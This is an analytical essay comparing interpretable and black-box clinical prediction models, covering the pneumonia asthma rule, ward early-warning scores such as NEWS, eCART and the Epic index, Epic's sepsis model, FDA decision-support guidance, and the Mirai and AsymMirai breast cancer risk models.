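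That gap probably exaggerates the neural network's advantage. The same logistic regression method scored 0.828 when the team trained it on 1,200 patients, and did worse when they added 401 more. They suspected that their way of choosing inputs was the cause. A set of 35 rules using 22 inputs scored 0.851, which was not statistically significantly different from the neural network's score. On these patients, at least, a fairly short, readable model lost little or no accuracy, as Rudin would expect.

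### Where the asthma rule came from

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the asthma rule, which came from an earlier project that Rich Caruana had worked on. The project's rule learner produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew this was wrong as a guide to treatment, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

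The pattern in the records was real, however. When people with asthma arrived with pneumonia, doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. The models' inputs described patients on admission and left out their later treatment. A model trained on these records therefore estimates a patient's chance of dying with the usual hospital care, but someone deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know the chance of dying without it.

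In 1997, Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They needed this assumption because their records covered only hospital patients, which they knew was not ideal. The assumption fails for people with asthma, because their low risk depends on the care that the model would recommend withholding.

Caruana and colleagues don't say how many patients had asthma or how many of those went to intensive care. The same pattern could also have appeared if doctors admitted people with asthma as a precaution even when their pneumonia was mild, because fewer of them would die even with ordinary care. In both cases, records of hospital patients can't show what would happen to someone with asthma who stayed at home.

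### Why the team gave up the neural network

The team reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the neural network must have found it too. This is plausible, since the network fitted the data at least as well and could use the same input. But Caruana and colleagues list several ways the team could have fixed that problem, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining the network without the patients who had it.

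The team worried most about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment that lowers their risk of death. A neural network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending these patients home. The team therefore went ahead only with models that people could read, including logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the team could correct this by changing one weight.

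This is a good argument for preferring a model that people can correct, but it holds only if they notice what needs correcting. Pregnancy was not among the 46 inputs in the 14,199 records, so a readable model trained on them would have had no pregnancy rule to find. The 1990s team also had readable models and still overlooked two patterns like the asthma one, which were not found until 2015.

### A model made of curves

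For the 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a generalized additive model, in which each input's curve converts its value into a number of points. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. They also added terms for pairs of inputs, which a person can read as a coloured grid. If p is the risk of death, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + (one curve for each input) + (one grid for each chosen pair)

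Here b is the baseline, and adding one point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a b of about −2.2. Suppose a patient is 86 and has a temperature above 41.5°C, and every other term is zero. A doctor can see that age contributes about 0.35 points and the fever about 1, which brings the total to −0.85 and the risk to 30%. Without the fever, the total would be −1.85 and the risk 14%.

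To build the model, a program first fits a curve for each input, using many small decision trees. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of inputs by how much each would reduce the remaining errors. The pneumonia model kept 10 pairs, for 56 terms in total. One pair was age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest had the highest risk, while among those without it, risk rose with age.

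The asthma curve again showed a lower predicted risk of death for patients with the disease. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommended investigating before changing the model.

The heart-rate curve had a strange shape because nobody in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, as the 1997 paper had explained in a note to its list of inputs. Caruana and colleagues worked out that normal rates were stored as zero and presented this as a surprising discovery. The curve was a good way to notice the problem, but reading the note would also have revealed it.

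The table gives the AUCs for pneumonia and for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The second task used 3,956 inputs and a test set of 100,823 patients. Random forests and LogitBoost are black-box methods that combine many decision trees.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
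| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs did about as well as the best black box on both tasks. The pneumonia test set had only 451 deaths, so each AUC in that column has a standard error of about 0.01, and the order of the models could partly be due to chance. Logistic regression was also at a disadvantage because it received age and other measurements as ranges that doctors had chosen. When the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

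The comparison doesn't include a neural network. Caruana and colleagues say the 1990s network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put the network's score at roughly 0.86. If so, the additive model was almost as accurate as the network.

### Editing a curve

An expert can correct the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The training program sets the average of each curve to zero and puts the overall death rate in b. Deleting a curve therefore leaves the average score unchanged.

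But the expert can't learn the correct value from either edit. Deleting the term gives a person with asthma the same predicted risk as a similar person without it, which is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. To redraw the term, someone has to decide how many points to give asthma, and they can't work that out from the records. They can't use the test set to check the edit either, because its patients with asthma received the same intensive care, so a good edit could lower the model's AUC.

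An edit may also miss other ways an input affects the prediction. One of the 46 inputs is the number of diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten diseases it counts. Deleting the asthma curve leaves asthma's effect through this count in place. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would create a different problem, because the program could then misleadingly lower the predicted risk for patients with wheezing or chronic lung disease, which are also inputs.

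An expert editing the model could misread the chest pain input. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues called it "history of chest pain", which sounds like past heart trouble, but the 1997 paper calls it pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. Doctors might have good reasons to treat the two differently, so an expert who relied on the 2015 label could delete the curve for the wrong reason. Caruana and colleagues did not report testing an edited model, so their study shows that editing is easy but not that it makes predictions safer.

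### Whether models trained on the same records agree

The method used to fit an additive model also affects its curves. Caruana and colleagues tried splines, which are smooth curves, in place of small trees. The broad trends were the same, with risk rising with age and with high fever, but the tree-based age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86. They suggested that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the jump at 86 might reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently.

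The spline model was less accurate, so Caruana and colleagues thought the extra detail in the tree-based curves was probably real. They also warned that any particular detail might come from chance or a correlation with something else, and that a curve could change if someone added or removed another input. An auditor should therefore be wary of explaining every bump. The asthma pattern is better supported because it appeared in the rules, the logistic regression and the additive model.

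In 1997, Cooper and colleagues checked how often five of their models, including the neural network and the logistic regression, made the same mistakes about individual patients. They compared the groups of patients that each model rated safest. When each group contained 30% of patients, 31 people who died were in at least one group. Twelve of them were in only one group, and one was in all five. When each group contained 60% of patients, 144 people who died were in at least one group, and 33 of them were in all five.

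This suggests that a second model could catch some of the first one's errors, especially when only the safest patients go home. Cooper and colleagues tried classing patients as safe only if all five models agreed. That made the safe group smaller, so they loosened the thresholds until it again held about 30% of patients. Of these, 0.8% died, compared with an average of about 1% when each model was used separately. None of their ways of combining the models was clearly better than using the best single model.

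### Whether another test would have found the flaw

Comparing the models' errors could not have exposed the asthma problem. If a person with asthma survived because of intensive care, any model that predicted "low risk" was correct according to the records. An ordinary subgroup test would have been falsely reassuring for the same reason. Predicted and actual death rates among people with asthma could have matched closely.

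A different test could have found the pattern in the neural network without anyone having to understand its weights. The team could have taken the record of each patient with asthma, changed only the asthma entry from "yes" to "no", and run the network again. If the predicted risk went up, the network was treating asthma as protective. Repeating this for all 46 inputs would have been quick but could have missed patterns that depended on several inputs at once. The published accounts don't mention such a test. A doctor would still have had to review the results and recognise that the asthma result was dangerous.

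Causal analysis could have helped if the team had asked what would happen to patients at home. Two of the eight methods in the 1997 comparison came from research on discovering causes, but the team used them to predict deaths under existing care. One produced signs that important variables were missing from the data but did not identify them. To estimate outcomes at home, the team needed records of treatment and of patients who stayed at home. Even without those records, a doctor who asked which patients did well only because of hospital care might have thought of asthma before anyone trained a model.

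The 2005 study did include patients treated at home. Of its 686 test patients, the neural network would have sent 394 home. Doctors had treated 262 of these at home, and two (0.8%) died or became severely ill. The other 132 had been treated in hospital, and three (2.3%) died or became severely ill. These numbers are too small to prove a difference. The network would have sent those 132 patients home instead, and Cooper and colleagues had to assume that they would have done equally well there.

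A trial can test that assumption. The 1997 paper proposed giving a model's predictions to some doctors and not others, then comparing their patients' outcomes. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors a model's predictions of death reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. But a trial that compares averages could miss harm to a small group, such as people with asthma.

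Caruana (2017) later argued in a talk that accuracy on test data is never enough. He said that even if a model trained on a million patients had an AUC of 0.95, it would be unsafe to use until an expert could understand and edit it. The asthma case supports his point about test data, but it is weaker evidence that experts must be able to read the model, because they could have found the same pattern in a black box by changing one input at a time.

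Running the two models side by side would not have been enough to protect people with asthma. The original logistic regression and the neural network probably both underestimated these patients' risk, so the models' agreement would have looked like confirmation. Once someone corrected the asthma weight in the logistic regression, the two models would disagree about some of these patients, and a doctor would have a reason to reassess them before sending them home.

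## Early-warning scores for hospital patients

Hospital wards are a good place to check whether black-box models are more accurate than models people can read, because both kinds have been built to spot patients who are getting worse. Nurses on many wards add up a short points score, and software companies offer programs whose calculations nobody on the ward can follow. When researchers ran both kinds on the same patients, one machine-learned score was clearly more accurate than the points score, but the most widely available proprietary one was not.

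### Scoring a patient with NEWS

The points score is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which dates from 2012. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes the current version, which NHS England recommends for adults. The score uses six measurements that nurses already take, each worth 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets two more points. The table shows an invented patient's score, based on the ranges in the Royal College's chart *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

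| Measurement | Patient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 96 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 1 |
| Total | | 6 |

A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor or a nurse from the acute team, and 7 or more calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. If the nurse gives this patient oxygen and the saturation rises to 97%, the patient loses one point for saturation but gains two for the oxygen, so the total rises to 7. The nurse can see that the score went up, even though the reading improved, because the patient now needs oxygen to reach a normal level.

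A nurse can also see what NEWS leaves out. A breathing rate of 22 scores two points whether it was 14 or 30 an hour ago, and age and blood tests don't count. The college advises against using the score for pregnant women or children under 16, and tells staff who are worried about a patient to call for help whatever the score.

### Six scores on the same patients

In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) tested how well six scores predicted whether a patient would die on a ward or go straight from a ward to intensive care within the next 24 hours. The study covered 362,926 hospital stays at seven campuses of Yale New Haven Health, in the north-eastern United States, between March 2019 and November 2023. One of these outcomes occurred in 16,693 of the stays (4.6%).

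eCART was the most accurate score. It uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Its AUC was 0.895, compared with 0.829 for NEWS, and it ranked first at all seven campuses. The Epic Deterioration Index, from the health-records company Epic Systems, had an AUC of 0.808. NEWS outperformed it at every campus, by 0.012 to 0.057. Another proprietary score, the Rothman Index, nearly matched NEWS at 0.828, and an older points score came last at 0.757.

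The Epic index's poor result is weak evidence against complex models. Yale New Haven Health (2024) described eCART as the only one of the six scores to use advanced machine learning. The Epic index may be a black box more because it is proprietary than because it is complicated.

The people who ran this comparison had a stake in it. The paper's affiliations include AgileMD, which markets eCART, and Edelson and Churpek helped develop eCART and describe it in Churpek, Carey and colleagues' *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025). Doctors could also see the Epic index during the study, while the researchers calculated NEWS and eCART afterwards. A high Epic score would count as a false alarm if a doctor responded to it and prevented a deterioration, but as a success if the doctor responded by moving the patient to intensive care. The results were similar at campuses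 with and without mobile alerts, which makes a large distortion from doctors' responses less likely.

Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS in two of three earlier studies. One of those, at Vanderbilt University, counted calls to the hospital's emergency team as deteriorations, and doctors may have made some of those calls because they had seen the index. Whether the Epic index does better than NEWS therefore seems to depend on the hospital and the outcome measured. eCART's lead at Yale New Haven was larger and more consistent, but it needs confirmation from researchers with no connection to the product.

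### From AUC to alerts per day

A ward manager can judge how eCART and NEWS differ in their effect on staff workload more easily from the number of patients staff would have to check than from the 0.066 gap between the AUCs, which may not sound large.

Edelson and colleagues took a NEWS of 5 as the standard and found the thresholds at which the other scores had the closest sensitivity. Over whole hospital stays, the sensitivities of NEWS, eCART and the Epic index were then within about two percentage points of one another. Dividing the totals by the 1,706 days of the study gives these daily figures for all seven campuses together:

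| | NEWS, 5 or more | eCART, 94 or more | Epic index, 41 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity over whole stays | 84.2% | 83.8% | 82.0% |
| Patients flagged per day | 68 | 43 | 71 |
| Flagged patients per day who did not deteriorate | 59 | 35 | 63 |
| Deteriorating patients missed in the whole study | 2,638 | 2,704 | 3,008 |

eCART would have flagged about 24 fewer patients each day than NEWS, but would have missed one more patient every 26 days. The Epic index would have both flagged and missed more patients than NEWS. These figures count each patient once per stay, so the number of separate alerts could be much higher.

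AUC doesn't show how large this difference is because it doesn't account for how rare deterioration is. The study's figures imply that about 110 of every 10,000 readings came in the 24 hours before a deterioration. A NEWS of 5 or more flagged 57 of these, along with 5.5% of the other 9,890 readings, or 544 false alarms. eCART also flagged 57, but only 2.8% of the others, or 277 false alarms. Its specificity was less than three percentage points higher, but that nearly halved the false alarms because almost all readings come from patients who are not about to deteriorate.

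AUC also doesn't measure how early a warning comes within the 24 hours, or how long before an event a patient first crosses the threshold. At the thresholds in the table, eCART flagged fewer patients than NEWS but gave later warnings, with a median of 22 hours from first alert to deterioration, compared with 31 for NEWS. At higher thresholds, matched to the specificity of a NEWS of 7, eCART flagged 4,809 fewer patients than NEWS and caught 1,473 more deteriorations. The median warning time at these thresholds was 11 hours for eCART, 8 hours for NEWS and one hour for the Epic index.

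A hospital that already records NEWS could keep it as a check on eCART with little extra work for nurses. The benefit depends on how many of the patients eCART missed were also missed by NEWS, and the totals don't show this. If both scores missed mostly the same patients, NEWS would add little. If they missed mostly different patients, flagging everyone with a high score on either would catch nearly all the deteriorations, but staff would have to check at least 115,301 patients instead of 73,761.

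Some disagreements between NEWS and eCART would be easy to explain. A patient with a long-standing irregular heartbeat may keep scoring points on NEWS for a fast pulse, while eCART can take into account that the pulse hasn't changed. A patient who was breathing fast last night but is breathing normally now gets no NEWS points for breathing rate, but eCART uses the highest rate from the past 24 hours. A nurse who knows about these differences has some idea of what to look up when the scores disagree.

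### Whether the trees or the inputs made the difference

Edelson and colleagues give two likely reasons for eCART's success. Gradient boosting handles missing values and inputs that affect one another well, and eCART has dozens of inputs that NEWS lacks, including trends over time. Only the first reason favours a black box, because a points score could also include extra inputs, such as last night's highest breathing rate.

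EL-Manzalawy, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *OASIS +*, kept the inputs the same. They started from OASIS, a points score that uses 10 facts about a patient's first day in intensive care, such as age, temperature and urine output. If x is the total number of points, the predicted risk of dying in hospital is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.1275x − 6.1746))

A score of 30 points gives a risk of about 9%, and 39 points gives about 23%. The researchers used records from one American hospital to train ensembles of 200 decision trees on the same 10 facts, then tested them on 9,566 other patients from that hospital. OASIS had an AUC of 0.77. The tree-based model they chose beat all nine existing points scores they tried, the best of which had an AUC of 0.80.

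So a black box can be more accurate than a points score even without extra inputs. But the comparison favoured the trees, because they were trained on patients from the hospital that supplied the test data, while the OASIS points were already fixed. The learning methods also did better with the original measurements than with the OASIS points, which suggests that part of the lost accuracy comes from grouping measurements into ranges. An additive model doesn't have to group them, and in the study by Caruana and colleagues, one did about as well as the best black box.

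A black box that is more accurate than a points score may therefore be no more accurate than the best interpretable model. To find out whether eCART's trees make it more accurate, researchers would have to compare it with an additive model that has the same inputs. eCART might still be more accurate, since Edelson and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradient boosting outperformed many other methods at predicting deterioration. But the gap could be much smaller than the one between eCART and NEWS. Edelson and colleagues recommend NEWS as the standard comparison for new scores. This is close to Rudin's proposal that developers report how well interpretable methods do, but NEWS is easier to outperform than a good additive model.

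OASIS also shows that a readable score can contain strange rules. It gives nine points for ages 78 to 89 but only seven for ages over 90. Perhaps intensive care units admit only the fitter people over 90, in which case the score has the same kind of flaw as the rule about asthma. A doctor can spot this by reading the table of points, but a strange rule is much harder to spot in a model made of 200 trees.

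### Epic's sepsis model since 2021

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong and others tested the model in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The results appear in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The AUC was 0.63, although Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

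Epic's original sepsis model is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. It was a penalised logistic regression, which doctors could have inspected if Epic had published it. One input was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert triggered by the prescription may come too late to be useful.

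Epic has since replaced the formula. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the version released in November 2022 uses gradient-boosted trees trained on local records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 stays at four American health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, about twice the proportion for the old one.

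The 0.63 from 2021 therefore no longer describes the model Epic offers, although more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the trees, because Epic also fixed earlier faults in its method and let hospitals tune the model to their own patients. A logistic regression with the same changes might have produced part of the improvement.

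The live alerts may also have made the new version look better. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics and the patient showed signs of organ failure. An alert that prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics could therefore help the patient meet this definition, which would make the alert count as correct. But the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four health systems, so this effect was probably small.

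The 60% sensitivity also overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model caught. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases there.

A sepsis model's alerts can be right more often at a hospital where its AUC is lower. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the new version had an AUC of 0.92, and 20% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was 0.85, but 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, because the condition was more than three times as common there. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold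 could get far too many alerts or miss most of its cases.

### Effects on deaths

A more accurate alert saves lives only if somebody acts on it in time. Edelson and colleagues cite two multi-hospital studies in which deaths among high-risk patients were lower after hospitals introduced an alert system. One evaluated a program at Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare provider, and the other an earlier version of eCART. After hospitals introduced eCART, nurses rechecked vital signs more often, and more patients were moved to intensive care, and sooner. These changes could plausibly have prevented deaths. The Kaiser study did not show a similar change in care, so the reason fewer patients died is less clear.

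Both results are associations. If a hospital hires more nurses or has less severely ill patients in the year it introduces an alert, deaths may fall for reasons unrelated to the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) cites a systematic review that found only one trial that randomly assigned individual patients. That trial found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care.

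The 2024 study looked at an alert that Stanford had built on the Epic index. According to Edelson and colleagues, patients who crossed the alert threshold of 65 appeared less likely than those who did not to need an emergency team or intensive care, or to have a cardiac arrest. Patients with higher scores should be sicker, so this suggests that the alert helped. But the study was small, and it measured the need for urgent care, not deaths. At Yale New Haven, a threshold of 65 would have picked up only 30% of the deteriorations.

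None of these results shows that replacing NEWS with a more accurate model would save lives. The Royal College of Physicians credits NEWS with "a step-change improvement in safety and clinical outcomes", but the college is judging its own score. Any alert might help if it makes nurses check on patients more often. A better test would be to randomly assign some wards to NEWS alerts and others to eCART alerts, and compare deaths.

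### The FDA and advice that a doctor can check

In the United States, whether the law treats a program as a medical device depends partly on whether a doctor can check its advice. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes how Congress exempted some software from device regulation in 2016. To qualify, software must meet four criteria: it must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work with medical information, it must offer recommendations to a health professional, and it must let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations rather than rely primarily on them.

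The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained in 2022 how it would apply these criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the agency had added conditions that the law didn't support. The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. A minor correction followed on 29 January.

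The corrected version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not legally binding and does not require an interpretable model. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, however complex or secret the software is. It adds that doctors will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the logic applied to their patient. A well-documented black box might therefore qualify. The FDA's examples of software that doesn't qualify include a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing which inputs it considered or which most influenced its advice.

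When the FDA decides whether to regulate ward alerts as devices, urgency matters more than how readable the model is. The FDA reasons that someone making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that people rely too much on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. Its examples of devices include alarms for sepsis and patient deterioration, and a calculator that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for the same calculator if it predicts events without that time limit.

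By this reasoning, a program that calculated NEWS and sounded an alarm would probably be a device too, even though a nurse could check the sum in less than a minute. The FDA's argument about time is weak for such a short score, but the agency makes no exception for one in its examples. Classing alerts as devices also doesn't ensure that the FDA examines them. When Edelson and colleagues published their comparison in 2024, the FDA had cleared only two general early-warning scores, eCART and the Rothman Index. The Epic index, the most widely available of these scores, had not been formally vetted.

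## Breast cancer risk read from mammograms

eCART has more inputs than NEWS as well as a more complicated calculation, so their results can't show how much accuracy a readable calculation costs. A pair of breast cancer models gives a cleaner comparison. Mirai is a neural network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. Researchers at Duke University kept its first stage and replaced the rest with a comparison of her two breasts. The resulting model, AsymMirai, uses the same images, and a radiologist can see which patch of tissue produced its score.

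### Three estimates for the same woman

Tyrer-Cuzick, a formula published in 2004, estimates a woman's breast cancer risk from a questionnaire. It uses the pattern of cancers in her family to estimate the chance that she carries a high-risk gene, then adjusts for personal facts such as her age at her first period. The original version does not use mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a review, notes that formulas of this kind estimate the average risk for women with similar risk factors. Two women who give the same answers get the same percentage, even if their mammograms look very different.

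Mirai reads the four images from a routine screening, which show each breast from above and at an angle from the side. A convolutional network, which detects visual patterns, turns each image into a grid of numbers. A transformer, another kind of neural network, then combines the four grids. The last layer starts from a baseline risk and adds an amount for each further year, giving five estimates of cancer risk, for one to five years ahead. *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting risk?* describes Mirai as largely a black box and says the reason it performs well is unclear.

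According to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, Mirai's developers had earlier compared Tyrer-Cuzick, which had an AUC of 0.62, with a simpler image network, which had 0.68. A readable logistic regression that used ordinary clinical risk factors and no image scored 0.67, nearly matching the network. Combining clinical factors with the network raised the AUC to 0.70.

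Mirai has performed much better in some places than in others. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* gives it a C-index, a version of the AUC that accounts for when each cancer appeared, of 0.76 to 0.81 in tests in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a C-index of 0.63 in Mexico, and only 0.55 on one make of machine there. An interpretable model could therefore look better or worse than Mirai just because the two were tested on different women.

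### How AsymMirai reuses part of Mirai

*AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the idea for the model arose by accident. The researchers wanted to run Mirai on public collections that held images of only one breast, so they mirrored each image to supply the missing side. Mirai gave every woman a low risk. They then mirrored images from women whose records included both breasts, and Mirai still predicted low risk, even when the image showed a lesion that needed attention.

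The result is good evidence that Mirai seldom predicts a high risk unless the two breasts differ, but it doesn't show that Mirai uses only that difference. A similar test could have exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia network.

AsymMirai makes the difference between the breasts the whole basis of the prediction:

1. Mirai's convolutional network turns each of the four images into a grid. Each cell holds a long list of numbers that describe the tissue there.
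2. The program flips the right breast's grid so that it lines up with the left one, and measures how much the two lists differ in each cell.
3. For each view, it finds the place with the largest difference. A red box, which covers a twenty-fifth of the image, marks this place for the radiologist.
4. It averages the largest difference from the two views to get the risk score.

*VMRA-MaR* (2025), a later model that borrows the second step, gives a formula for it. If L and R are the lists for matching cells in the left and right breasts, the difference is

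D = √((L₁ − R₁)² + (L₂ − R₂)² + …)

If each list had only three numbers, 2, 5 and 1 on the left and 2, 1 and 4 on the right, D would be the square root of 0 + 16 + 9, which is 5. If 5 were the largest difference in the view from above and 3 the largest in the side view, the average would be 4. The version of AsymMirai in *Mammo-FM* (2025) also has trained weights that determine how much each number in the list counts.

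Radiologists already treat a difference between the breasts as a warning sign. *STA-Risk* (2025) cites earlier work that linked simple measurements, such as a difference in density, to short-term cancer risk.

### How much of AsymMirai is interpretable

A person could check the subtraction, the choice of the largest difference and the averaging with a calculator, but nobody can follow the first step, in which a network with millions of weights turns the image into lists of numbers. The red box shows where the breasts differ most according to those lists, but not what kind of difference the network detected, which could be a dense area, a cluster of calcium deposits or a fold of skin. The box is also slightly imprecise, because the numbers in each cell depend partly on the surrounding tissue.

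AsymMirai is therefore only partly interpretable, as Rudin, one of its two senior authors, uses the term. It still has an advantage over an ordinary heatmap, because the red box marks the difference that AsymMirai used to compute its score. But an expert who dislikes what the box shows can't correct the model by redrawing a curve, which is possible with the additive model for pneumonia.

AsymMirai is also limited as a check on Mirai because the two models share a first stage. If that stage fails to capture some feature of the tissue, both models will miss it. AsymMirai isn't just a copy of Mirai's scores, though, because Donnelly and colleagues trained it on whether women developed cancer. *Mammo-FM* replaces the shared stage with a different image network, which should make AsymMirai's errors less like Mirai's. But it also trains this new version partly to reproduce Mirai's five-year risks,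 which should have the opposite effect.

### Accuracy on the same patients

The study drew on 210,067 screening examinations of 81,824 patients at Emory University in Atlanta. Most of these were used to train AsymMirai or set aside for other tests. The comparison with Mirai used 16,314 patients, 236 of whom developed cancer. Fewer patients had records long enough to test the predictions for later years.

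| Years ahead | Patients | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 10,523 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 6,807 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The one-year figures are the least useful because some cancers found within a year may already have been present at the screening, and neither model is meant for diagnosis. At five years, AsymMirai's advantage over guessing is about a quarter smaller than Mirai's.

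Mirai was slightly more accurate in this study. A test that accounts for both models having scored the same women gave a P value of 0.002 for the difference at one year and below 0.001 at every later year. Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar and note that the models' 95% confidence intervals overlap, but that is a weak argument here because an unusually difficult group of patients would lower both AUCs together.

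Testing both models on the same patients also avoided overstating the gap between them. An earlier study of Mirai at Emory had reported a five-year AUC of 0.76, but it included mammograms that doctors had ordered to investigate a possible problem. When Donnelly and colleagues removed these, Mirai's AUC fell to 0.71. Comparing AsymMirai's 0.66 with the published 0.76 would have given a gap of 0.10 instead of 0.05.

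The gap in accuracy between the two models also varied between groups of women. Among those under 50, the five-year AUCs were almost equal, at 0.65 for AsymMirai and 0.66 for Mirai, although this group had few cancers. Among African American women they were 0.61 and 0.68, compared with 0.70 and 0.74 among White women. Simplifying the model thus seems to have reduced accuracy more for African American women, for whom Mirai was already less accurate. Donnelly and colleagues attribute AsymMirai's uneven performance to Mirai's first stage, because less than 4% of Mirai's training data came from African American patients.

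### Whether the models pick out the same women

The correlation between AsymMirai's and Mirai's scores was between 0.68 and 0.70, depending on the year. Squaring 0.70 gives 0.49, so AsymMirai's score accounts for about half of the variation in Mirai's. This fits Donnelly and colleagues' conclusion that differences between the breasts are "a key" to Mirai's reasoning, but the other half of the variation remains unexplained.

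A hospital would care more about whether Mirai and AsymMirai put the same women in their high-risk groups than about how closely their scores correlate. The main text of the study doesn't report this overlap, but the correlation allows a rough estimate. If each model flagged the riskiest 100 of 1,000 women, and the scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.70, only about 47 women would be on both lists. Each model would flag another 53 that the other didn't. Real risk scores don't follow bell curves closely, so the true overlap could be quite different.

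It would be most useful to count the cancers among the 106 women on only one list. If three of Mirai's 53 and two of AsymMirai's 53 developed cancer, Mirai would be right about 54 of the 106, or 51%, by the formula for disagreements. That percentage makes the models look interchangeable even though Mirai would have found three cancers and AsymMirai two, because most of these women never get cancer and whichever model left them off its list was right.

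### When the difference stays in one place

AsymMirai marks a location with a box, so researchers can check whether it marks the same tissue at the next screening. Donnelly and colleagues did this for 10,001 patients with repeated examinations. The box moved by no more than 40% of its size, or about two centimetres, in 549 of them. The three-year AUC was 0.92 for the 183 of these patients with enough follow-up, compared with 0.68 for all patients.

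The researchers had expected this result because they thought the box would settle on abnormal tissue before a tumour formed. That did happen for some women. Of the 549 women with a stable box, five developed cancer, and in four of them the box had been on or next to the place where a biopsy later found it. But most of the 549 had changed little between screenings, and the group's cancer rate was only 0.9%, compared with 2.6% for the whole Emory collection.

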